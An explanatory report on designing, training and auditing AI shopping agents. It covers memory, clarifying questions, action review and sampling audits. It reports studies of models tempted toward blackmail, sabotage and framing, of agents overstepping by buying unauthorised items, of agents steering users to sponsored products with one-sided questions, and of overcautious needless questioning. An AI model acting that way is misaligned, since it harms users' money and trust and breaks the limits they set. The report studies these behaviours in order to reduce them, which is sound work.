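General training can teach an agent to ask about flavours, but not which flavour a particular household likes. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) handles this by keeping a written memory for each user and leaving the model unchanged. The agent searches the memory before each task and asks the user if it finds nothing relevant. If it then gets something wrong, the user can correct it. The agent saves what it learns from the user's answers and corrections.

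In their shopping test, the agent chooses one of three products or buys nothing. Each simulated user has a list of acceptable values for each feature, and one unacceptable feature rules a product out. The researchers made many products attractive in every respect but one. The agent first learned the tastes of 20 users over 45 shopping tasks each, then did new tasks without feedback. The users' tastes then changed, and the agent repeated both stages.

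| Agent | Success with original tastes | Success after tastes changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before buying | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections afterwards | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 41.3% | 70.3% |

An agent with no memory did little better than random guessing among the four options. Later scores were higher, probably in part because the agents had more feedback in memory by then. The best agent still got about three tasks in ten wrong.

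Agents that only asked questions beforehand struggled when tastes changed because they stopped asking once their notes seemed to answer the question. A household that once told its agent to buy chocolate cake may keep getting it every year after the child stops liking it. Liang and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, an agent that corrects its memory after the first error makes about one mistake per change in taste, while one that never takes corrections keeps making mistakes indefinitely.

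One mistake per change is acceptable when the agent is learning about cake, but not when it is learning about a new allergy. The test also scores buying something unsuitable the same as failing to buy something suitable. An agent that uses this kind of memory should therefore confirm allergies and medicines with the user periodically, even when its notes seem certain. It should also record where each note came from, so that it doesn't treat a guess from an old order as an instruction.

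*Shopping Companion* trains the model with a score for each search as well as for the final recommendation. If a product search returns ten items and two match the target products, that search earns 0.2. It scores searches of the user's past conversations in the same way, rewarding the model for finding those that contain relevant preferences. The model therefore learns which steps helped, even when the attempt fails.

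The researchers added these intermediate scores because of how GPT-5 had failed. It often misjudged the user's preferences in the first few steps, then spent the rest of the task searching for the wrong thing. Other times it recommended products without checking important attributes. Training on examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 25.0% to 51.5%. Rewarding the final result brought it to 59.5%, and scoring each search brought it to 63.5%, just below GPT-5's 64.5%.

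For an agent that spends money, one flaw in the scoring is that the simulated user offered no corrections during training, so the model had no chance to learn the value of asking a question. Corrections that told GPT-5 which preferences it had missed or got wrong, but not what those preferences were, raised its success rate from 64.5% to 70.0%.

When scoring the final recommendation, the reward also treats keeping to the budget as one point among many. It is one of twelve for a bundle of three products with six required preferences. An otherwise perfect bundle that exceeds the budget would earn 11/12 of the marks, even though the benchmark counts it as a failure. A developer should give an order that breaks a hard limit a negative score, even if it meets every other requirement.

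### Holding back an action

Some methods control what the model can do without changing its training. *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a customer-service agent into three roles. A navigator keeps a written record of the user's aim, the constraints, the progress and any missing information. An operator talks to the user and proposes actions. A director, which is a stronger model, reviews any action that would change something, such as placing an order, and can approve it, send it back for revision or stop it.

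In the grocery case, the record might list the replacement cake's flavour as missing information. If the operator tried to check out, the director should notice the gap and send the order back, and the operator could then ask the family. The operator could search for cakes without approval because searching changes nothing.

In retail tasks, the full system raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 42.6% to 58.8%. The share of its consequential actions that were correct rose from 78.5% to 89.1%. In airline tasks, success rose from 36.7% to 42.7%, and the share of correct actions from 83.8% to 90.3%. The written record alone, without the director, raised average success in retail from 41.2% to 50.0%, and it helped most in long conversations.

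Using a stronger model explains only part of the improvement. When Yang and colleagues had the stronger model rewrite the record at the same points without giving a verdict on the action, success improved much less. This fits Shimizu and colleagues' finding that a model can judge a purchase better when checking is its only job.

The director was better at enforcing rules than at detecting misunderstandings. Averaged over four models, failures caused by policy violations fell from 31.7% to 10.5% in airline tasks, but failures to do what the user wanted fell only from 18.5% to 15.2%. In retail tasks, failures to do what the user wanted fell from 20.7% to 10.8%. If the navigator never records that the cake is for Saturday, the director may approve one that arrives on Sunday.

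A check that stops actions can also stop good ones. For Qwen3-32B in airline tasks, a version that could only send actions back succeeded more often than the full system (48.7% compared with 42.7%). A shopping agent could handle the simplest part of this check with ordinary code that blocks payment while the record lists an unsettled choice, but the model would still have to identify that there was a choice to settle.

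| Method | What it changes | What happens when the provider switches models |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards scaled by certainty | The model | The new model needs the training again |
| CIGAsk | The model | The new model needs the training again |
| *Shopping Companion* | The model | The new model needs the training again |
| Liang and colleagues' memory | Notes about each user | The notes remain |
| NOD | A record and a check around the model | Both remain but need retesting |

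Suri and colleagues also built a version that uses a model without further training. It scores possible questions by how much they would narrow down the request, then subtracts a penalty for each time the agent has already asked about the same detail. On ambiguous tasks with GPT-4o, it asked 1.39 questions on average, compared with 2.68 for a standard agent, and got 60% of its actions exactly right instead of 43%. The repetition penalty reduced questions by 18–27% with almost no loss of accuracy.

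### Narrow rules and explained principles

A developer can train an agent on a narrow rule, such as "ask before buying final-sale clothes", or on a principle with its reason, such as "ask before buying something the user can't return, because the user will pay for a mistake". Both cover a final-sale coat, but only the principle covers a birthday cake with a child's name on it, which the user also can't return.

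Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for an agreed scope before an agent does extended work on its own. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects, including spending, are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. The Model Spec also says agents should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and tell the user about them.

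Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to judgement during the task. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the constitution is meant to teach the model "how to think, not just what to do". Under it, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. Because waiting for an answer can cause delays, the constitution encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime or to make reversible choices. Pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

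A shopping agent overreaches, roughly, when it does something the user "would forbid if asked." The Model Spec's agreed scope suits the $80 limit, which the household can set in advance. Nobody expected the cake to sell out, so the constitution's approach suits that case. Neither document sets an amount above which an agent must ask, so a developer still has to teach the agent that a $4 difference may matter for a cake but a 20-cent difference doesn't matter for tomatoes.

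The best evidence on whether explanations help comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations that tempted them to commit blackmail, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

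Those examples closely resembled the test, so the researchers also trained the model on quite different material, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

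None of this research tested shopping. A model should almost never blackmail anyone, whereas buying is usually right, so a model could become more reluctant to blackmail without getting better at telling a routine substitution from one it should ask about. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their tests cover a limited set of situations. Their results justify trying explained examples in a shopping agent, but we can't predict from them how much overreach or overcaution would fall.

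The same researchers still consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as falling for one particular trick. For a shopping agent, misreading "$80 including delivery" could be such a fault. Treating a lack of objection as permission is a broader fault, and training only on examples about delivery fees is unlikely to fix it.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason to include explanations. It found that two models with identical fine-tuning could generalise to different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on first. A model that sees many examples of asking about final-sale coats could learn to ask about coats, about sales or about anything nonreturnable. Documents that explain why returns matter could make it more likely to learn to ask about anything nonreturnable.

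### A training set for the grocery order

For every kind of item, the training set should include cases where the agent should buy, cases where it should ask, and cases where it should decline. If every cake example ends in a question, the agent may learn to ask about cakes regardless of the facts of the case. The last column covers cases where the user has already answered the question the agent would ask, so it should act without asking again.

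| Item | Buy | Ask | Decline | Already answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopped tomatoes | Another brand, same size, 20 cents more | Only a large pack is left, and it takes the order to $82 | The user wrote "no substitutes for the tomatoes" | The user has agreed to plum tomatoes |
| Nut-free cereal bars | A familiar bar whose current label rules out nuts and traces | The label is unclear, and the user can read it | The label lists almonds | The user has read this label and approved the bar |
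| Birthday cake | The user wrote "any nut-free cake under $25", and one fits | Vanilla and lemon are available, and the user has mentioned neither | The only cake left arrives on Sunday | The user approved the vanilla cake at $22 |

Each of these twelve cases needs close variants that change one fact. If the approved vanilla cake now costs $30, the earlier answer doesn't cover it, and the agent should ask again. If only the packaging has changed, the agent should buy the cake. These variants teach the agent what an answer covers, which a simple rule against repeated questions would not.

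People disagree about many purchases, so each training example should state enough about the household to make one action right. Without those details, the model would learn the average taste of whoever labelled the examples. One family might say that any cake will do, while another might say that the flavour matters more than the price, and the correct action depends on which they said. A policy card similarly makes the correct action depend on one person's recorded choices.

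The example responses should include a short reason based on the facts. For the cake, the reason could be "The family asked for chocolate and can't return a cake, so I'll check before choosing vanilla." Since the financial question-answering model learned nothing about when to ask from examples alone, the developer should then have the agent practice with simulated shoppers. Some shoppers should answer fully, some should reveal only what the agent asks about, and some should not reply before the deadline.

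Suppose the four columns are equally common. A correct purchase or refusal scores 1, each question subtracts 0.1, and a purchase made without a necessary question or against the user's wishes scores −4. An agent that always buys averages −1.5. One that handles every case perfectly averages 0.975, but one that always asks averages 0.9, because it gets the right result after each question. A developer who looked only at the average score could mistake constant asking for near-perfect judgement.

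A penalty of 0.5 for asking a question the user has already answered would lower the constant asker's average to 0.8. The developer could also increase the penalty for each question after the third in an order, in line with the caps that worked on existing agents. The training should also include complete 30-item orders, because asking may be right for only three of the 30 items in a real order, compared with a quarter of the cases in a balanced set.

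The final test should use kinds of purchase that were left out of training, since rules learned on clothes failed on hotels. Like PayBench, it should use matched cases, and give credit only when the agent handles every version correctly. A personalised birthday banner that the shop won't take back would be a useful case. If the agent asks about custom cakes but orders the banner with a misspelt name, it has learned something about cakes but very little about checking whether a purchase can be reversed.

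## Auditing an agent in use

Real households will make requests that even a carefully designed final test doesn't cover, so a company that runs a shopping agent has to keep checking what the agent buys. This audit has five steps.

1. Define a breach before looking at any purchases.
2. Keep the records that someone would need to recognise one.
3. Draw a sample of purchases, partly at random and partly from the riskier kinds.
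4. Have reviewers judge each purchase on what the agent knew at the time.
5. Put the breaches right, deal with their causes and audit again.

### What counts as a breach

A purchase is a breach if the agent couldn't reasonably have believed that the user allowed it, given the instruction and what the agent had seen or should have checked. The outcome doesn't affect whether a purchase is a breach. If an agent buys cereal bars for the household with the nut allergy without reading the ingredient list, that is a breach even if the bars contain no nuts. If the agent reads a label that rules out nuts but the manufacturer printed the wrong label, the agent has committed no breach, even though the result is far worse.

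Users can also like a purchase they never authorised. If someone asks an agent to find a raincoat and it buys one they love, the agent has still treated "find" as "buy", and next time it might buy one they hate.

### Why complaints and returns miss most breaches

Complaints and returns are easy to count, but they reveal a breach only if the user notices it, minds, and acts. If an agent commits 1,000 breaches, for example, users might notice 400, mind 200 of those, and complain about 50.

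People may not notice when a shopping agent is biased. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an ebook from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot was told to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% of its users reported noticing any bias.

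The researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. People whom the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as the others. Even after learning which books were sponsored, only about 5% more of them took the money. A shop that tracked only returns would have seen almost nothing unusual. The books cost the participants nothing, so people might check a $300 purchase more carefully. But when an agent buys by itself, they have less to check because they never see the alternatives.

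### What to record

| Record | What it should contain | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's exact words, and any standing instructions with their dates | Whether the agent had authority to buy |
| Options seen | Every product the agent considered, with its price and position on the page | Whether it passed over a better choice |
| Evidence | Copies of labels, fees and return terms as they appeared then | Whether it had grounds for its choice |
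| Questions | Each question, the answer and the time | Whether it asked about the right things |
| Approvals | The screen the user saw, what they approved and how long they took, plus any signed mandate | Whether the approval covered this purchase |
| Purchase | The final basket, the charge and any later changes | Whether the order matched the decision |
| Report | The message the user received | Whether the user learned what had changed |

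The agent has to save copies of shop pages because shops change them. The record should also include the model version, since an upgrade can change what the agent buys.

No single company holds all the records needed to audit a purchase. Luitel imagines an agent that orders a shirt it was only supposed to find. The retailer has the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing connects the charge to the task. Luitel proposes a task reference, a random label for one job that every company involved would store with its own record. The provider would tie the label to the user's approved limits in a signed document.

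The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require companies to link their records. AP2 supplies some of the links, but it doesn't specify how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

### A test market with complete records

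*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market where researchers can see what complete records add to an audit. Buying and selling agents send proposals to a platform, which checks them against the market's rules. Only accepted proposals change orders, stock and payments. For each decision, the system stores who acted, what they decided, whether the platform accepted it, what happened next and what changed in the market. Anyone can reapply the accepted changes in order from the saved opening state and confirm that they produce the same result. They can then score the run again without a model. The replay verifies what happened, but it can't recover the model's reasoning.

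Ten models attempted 200 tasks covering many kinds of buying and selling, and 60 tasks using a catalogue of 785,022 listings. Average scores ranged from 65.9% to 85.6% on the first set and from 56.1% to 91.4% on the second. On the first set, 861 of the 2,000 runs lost some credit. In 99 of these, the market ended in the same state as after a fully correct run, so an auditor who saw only the final orders and payments could not have distinguished them from correct runs. An auditor who saw the full sequence of the agent's public actions, but not the platform's checks or their effects, would still have been unable to distinguish 45 such runs.

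In one run, the buyer had to spend at most $140, get at least a year's warranty and put quality first. Claude Sonnet 5 found two products that met both limits. It bought one for $91 with a quality score of 82 and passed over one for $108 with a score of 96. Every spending check would allow this purchase, and only someone with both the instruction and the list of options could see the mistake.

The other traders in the market follow fixed rules and the catalogue never changes, so the scores don't predict how often an agent will make mistakes in real shops. But the correct answers in this market are known, unlike those for real purchases. A company could give its own reviewers some of the market's records and count how many of the known errors they find.

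### How many purchases to review

Suppose reviewers check 300 purchases, chosen at random from 100,000, and find no breaches. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that 300 random purchases contain no breach is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a company reviews a random sample of 300 out of 100,000 purchases and finds no breaches, it can be fairly confident that the breach rate is below about 1%. That still allows for about 1,000 breaches among the 100,000 purchases. When a sample of n purchases contains no breaches, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews with no breaches. A single breach among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

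The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every breach. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The calculation also assumes that purchases are independent, but a single misread instruction could cause errors in all 30 items of a grocery order. For groceries, it is safer to count each order as one purchase.

### Looking where breaches are likely

Most purchases are routine, so reviewers who check a random sample spend most of their time on routine purchases. An auditor can learn more by sampling more of the kinds of purchases that cause trouble. Substitutions are one kind, because the user didn't choose the item. Final sales are another, because a mistake is hard to undo and most of the people Shimizu and colleagues asked wanted to confirm such purchases. Purchases with totals just below the limit also belong in the sample, because the agent may have split an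 order, left out a fee or treated the limit as a target.

The table gives an invented example. A purchase that fits several categories goes in the first one that applies.

| Kind of purchase | Purchases | Reviewed | Breaches found | Estimated breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 8,000 | 150 | 6 | 320 |
| Final sale | 3,000 | 100 | 5 | 150 |
| Total within 5% of the limit | 4,000 | 100 | 2 | 80 |
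| Everything else | 85,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| All purchases | 100,000 | 650 | 13 | 550 |

The reviewers found breaches in 13 of 650 purchases, or 2%, but that overstates the problem because they deliberately looked at risky purchases. To correct for this, the auditor applies each category's breach rate to all the purchases in that category. For example, the reviewers found 6 breaches in 150 substitutions, or 4%, which implies 320 breaches among all 8,000 substitutions. Adding up the categories gives an estimated 550 breaches, or 0.55% of all purchases.

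A random sample of 650 would have included only about 20 final sales and three or four breaches, too few to learn much about their causes. The estimates are still rough, since six breaches in 150 could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 1.5% and 8.5%. The auditor also has to review ordinary purchases, because even after 300 clean reviews, that category could contain nearly 850 breaches, more than the estimate for the other three categories combined.

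### Judging a purchase

Reviewers should judge a purchase using only the records up to the moment it was made. If they know that a child had an allergic reaction or that the user returned a coat, they will probably judge the decision more harshly. After giving a verdict, they can check the agent's report against the receipt.

Two people should judge each purchase separately. Shoppers disagree a good deal about what an agent may buy without asking, so reviewers will too, and they should be allowed to answer "unclear". If they have to choose between "breach" and "no breach", the breach rate will depend heavily on who did the reviewing. If many purchases of one kind are judged unclear, the product should probably get a clearer instruction from its users. The company could also ask some users whether they would have wanted the agent to check with them first, ideally before the item arrives, so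 that their answers don't depend on whether they like it.

Reviewers should also record how serious each breach is, so that one box of bars with nuts counts for more than 50 tins of tomatoes that each cost 20 cents too much.

### Measuring overcaution

Reviewers should mark the agent's needless questions as well as its breaches. A question is needless if the agent already had the answer or could have looked it up, or if every likely answer would have led to the same purchase.

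A sample of purchases won't include abandoned orders, so the auditor has to draw a separate sample of tasks that ended without a purchase. In some, the agent will have been right not to buy. In others, the agent will have given up although a suitable product was available, or the user will have stopped replying after the agent's fifth question.

Unread approvals are harder to detect, but timing helps, since someone who approves a 30-item basket in two seconds hasn't read it. With users' consent, a company could also occasionally put a harmless mistake in the basket it shows them and have the software correct it before ordering. If most people approve the mistake, the agent is probably asking too often, and the approvals in its records are weak evidence of what users wanted.

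### Testing for loyalty

Reviewing single purchases rarely exposes disloyalty, because an agent can usually defend each choice that earns its provider a commission. A better test is to give the agent the same task twice, changing only something that shouldn't matter to the user.

An auditor could pick two similar hotels and tell the agent, in the form its provider normally uses, that the first pays a 15% commission and the second 5%. The auditor then swaps the commissions and runs the task again. A loyal agent chooses the same hotel both times, apart from random variation. Suppose that in 400 such pairs of runs, the agent picks the higher-commission hotel both times in 30 pairs, the lower-commission hotel both times in 10, and the same hotel both times in the other 360. Random variation alone should produce the two kinds of switch about equally often, and a split at least this uneven would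 occur only about once in 450 tests. On net, the agent would be favouring the higher commission in 20 of the 400 pairs, or 5%.

The same method can test the effect of a product's position on the page, a "sponsored" tag or a brand name. Brand results are the hardest to interpret because brand can be a fair clue to quality, so a change in the agent's choice is weaker evidence of bias. The auditor should also check which products reached the agent, since a provider could leave low-commission hotels out of the search results even if the model chose fairly among the rest.

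In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) ran a related test on travel recommendations. One AI model wrote messages recommending trips, and another played the traveller. In 143 borderline cases, the simulated traveller accepted the same trip 7.69 percentage points more often after a message from a model that knew it was selling for commission than after a plain factual description. A second traveller model showed a smaller effect. The sales messages differed from the descriptions in style as well as motive, so swapping commissions is a cleaner test. Liu also points out that a travel company can't detect steering from its sales figures, because a booking counts the same whether the hotel suited the traveller or just paid a higher commission.

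In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements of what sways a shopping agent. They built a mock online shop with eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, that showed eight products at a time. For each category, they generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, tags, prices, ratings and review counts. The agent had to choose something suitable for a typical person. Because the changes were random, any effect on the choice came from the change and not from the product's quality.

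The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add the shop's "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models discounted advertising but strongly favoured products the shop endorsed, and a shop can endorse whatever it wants to sell. Position also affected their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner, and GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column. Telling the models to ignore position did little to stop this.

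The latest version of Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues' *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* adds models from December 2025. Its poster lists them as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and describes tags and positions as having the same kinds of effect. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, one fitness watch went from about 45% of Claude's choices to 77% with the upgrade, and from 25% of GPT's to 6%. None of the six models is a leading one now, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest, but swings this large are a good reason to repeat a loyalty test after every upgrade.

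An agent's settings and the wording of a request can also change an audit's result. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens removed the sponsorship effect in all twelve, though harmful sponsored products remained a concern. An auditor who words every request carefully, or tests with more reasoning effort than customers get, could therefore miss steering that ordinary users encounter.

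An agent can also steer users through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. One pair is more comfortable, and the other is better in a different respect. If the agent asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life, most people will say comfort, and the comfortable pair will look like the obvious choice even for someone who cares most about the quality the agent didn't ask about.

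In 40 simulated cases, instructing the questioner to ask in this one-sided way raised the share of sponsored products chosen from 40% to 70%, although the model that made the final choice had no information about the sponsorship. Telling the questioner only that the platform would benefit changed nothing, so these results provide no evidence that agents ask one-sided questions unprompted. An AI judge rated all 20 one-sided recommendations it examined as consistent with the conversation. It flagged the problem only when assessing whether the question had covered the main trade-off. The auditor should therefore apply the swap test to the agent's questions as well as its purchases.

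### Acting on the results

The company should first tell the affected users and offer to correct the purchase. It can then search all its records for the same pattern. If reviewers find that an agent counted a $1 trial as costing only $1, a simple program can look for every other trial it bought. Breaches found this way need correcting, but they don't belong in the estimated breach rate because they weren't sampled at random.

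It helps to decide the consequences of audit findings before anyone has a reason to argue about them. For example, a single purchase that ignored an allergy could suspend automatic substitutions for all allergy-related items, and a breach rate above 1% for final sales could make the agent confirm every such purchase. If reviewers find no breaches but many needless questions about substitute tomatoes, the agent should get more discretion over tomatoes.

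### Who should audit

The provider is best placed to do routine audits because it has most of the records and can change the commission in a test, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders can run test purchases and, if they control a shop, change its prices and tags, but they can't see the agent's instructions or the commissions its provider receives. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents prominent AI agents, found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields it tried to fill in. Most research on AI product recommendations sends researchers' own questions to a model through an API, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out, and the consumer app may behave differently.

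The provider could reasonably audit continuously while an independent auditor repeats part of the work. The independent auditor should draw its own sample, because a provider that chose the purchases could leave out embarrassing ones. It should also be able to run swap tests on the version customers use. Retailers and card companies would need to confirm the charges and baskets. No common standard for this exists yet. Luitel notes that the US standards agency NIST has begun work on agents' identity and permissions, but it proposes to start with agents inside organisations and leave consumer agents that deal with many companies for later.

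### The privacy cost

Full records are intrusive because a year of one household's orders could reveal an illness, a pregnancy, a religion and when the house is empty. The questions and answers may reveal even more, because people explain their choices to an agent in ways they wouldn't on a checkout page. Even a random task reference lets companies connect a person's activity across services, so Luitel would make it short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in that task.

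Much of the privacy risk comes from keeping every record indefinitely, which an audit doesn't require. The provider could keep each full record until the periods for returning the goods and disputing the charge have passed, then delete it unless it was sampled for the audit. Reviewers don't need names, addresses or card numbers. Copies of product pages contain little personal information, so the provider can store them separately and for longer.

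Removing more than that from the records soon makes the review useless. A reviewer who can't see that a child has a nut allergy can't tell that the cereal bars were a breach. Users should therefore know before their first order that a person may read some of their records, and they should be able to exclude particular purchases from the sample. If many people exclude their medicines, reviewers will learn little about how the agent handles them, and the agent should have less discretion over medicines.
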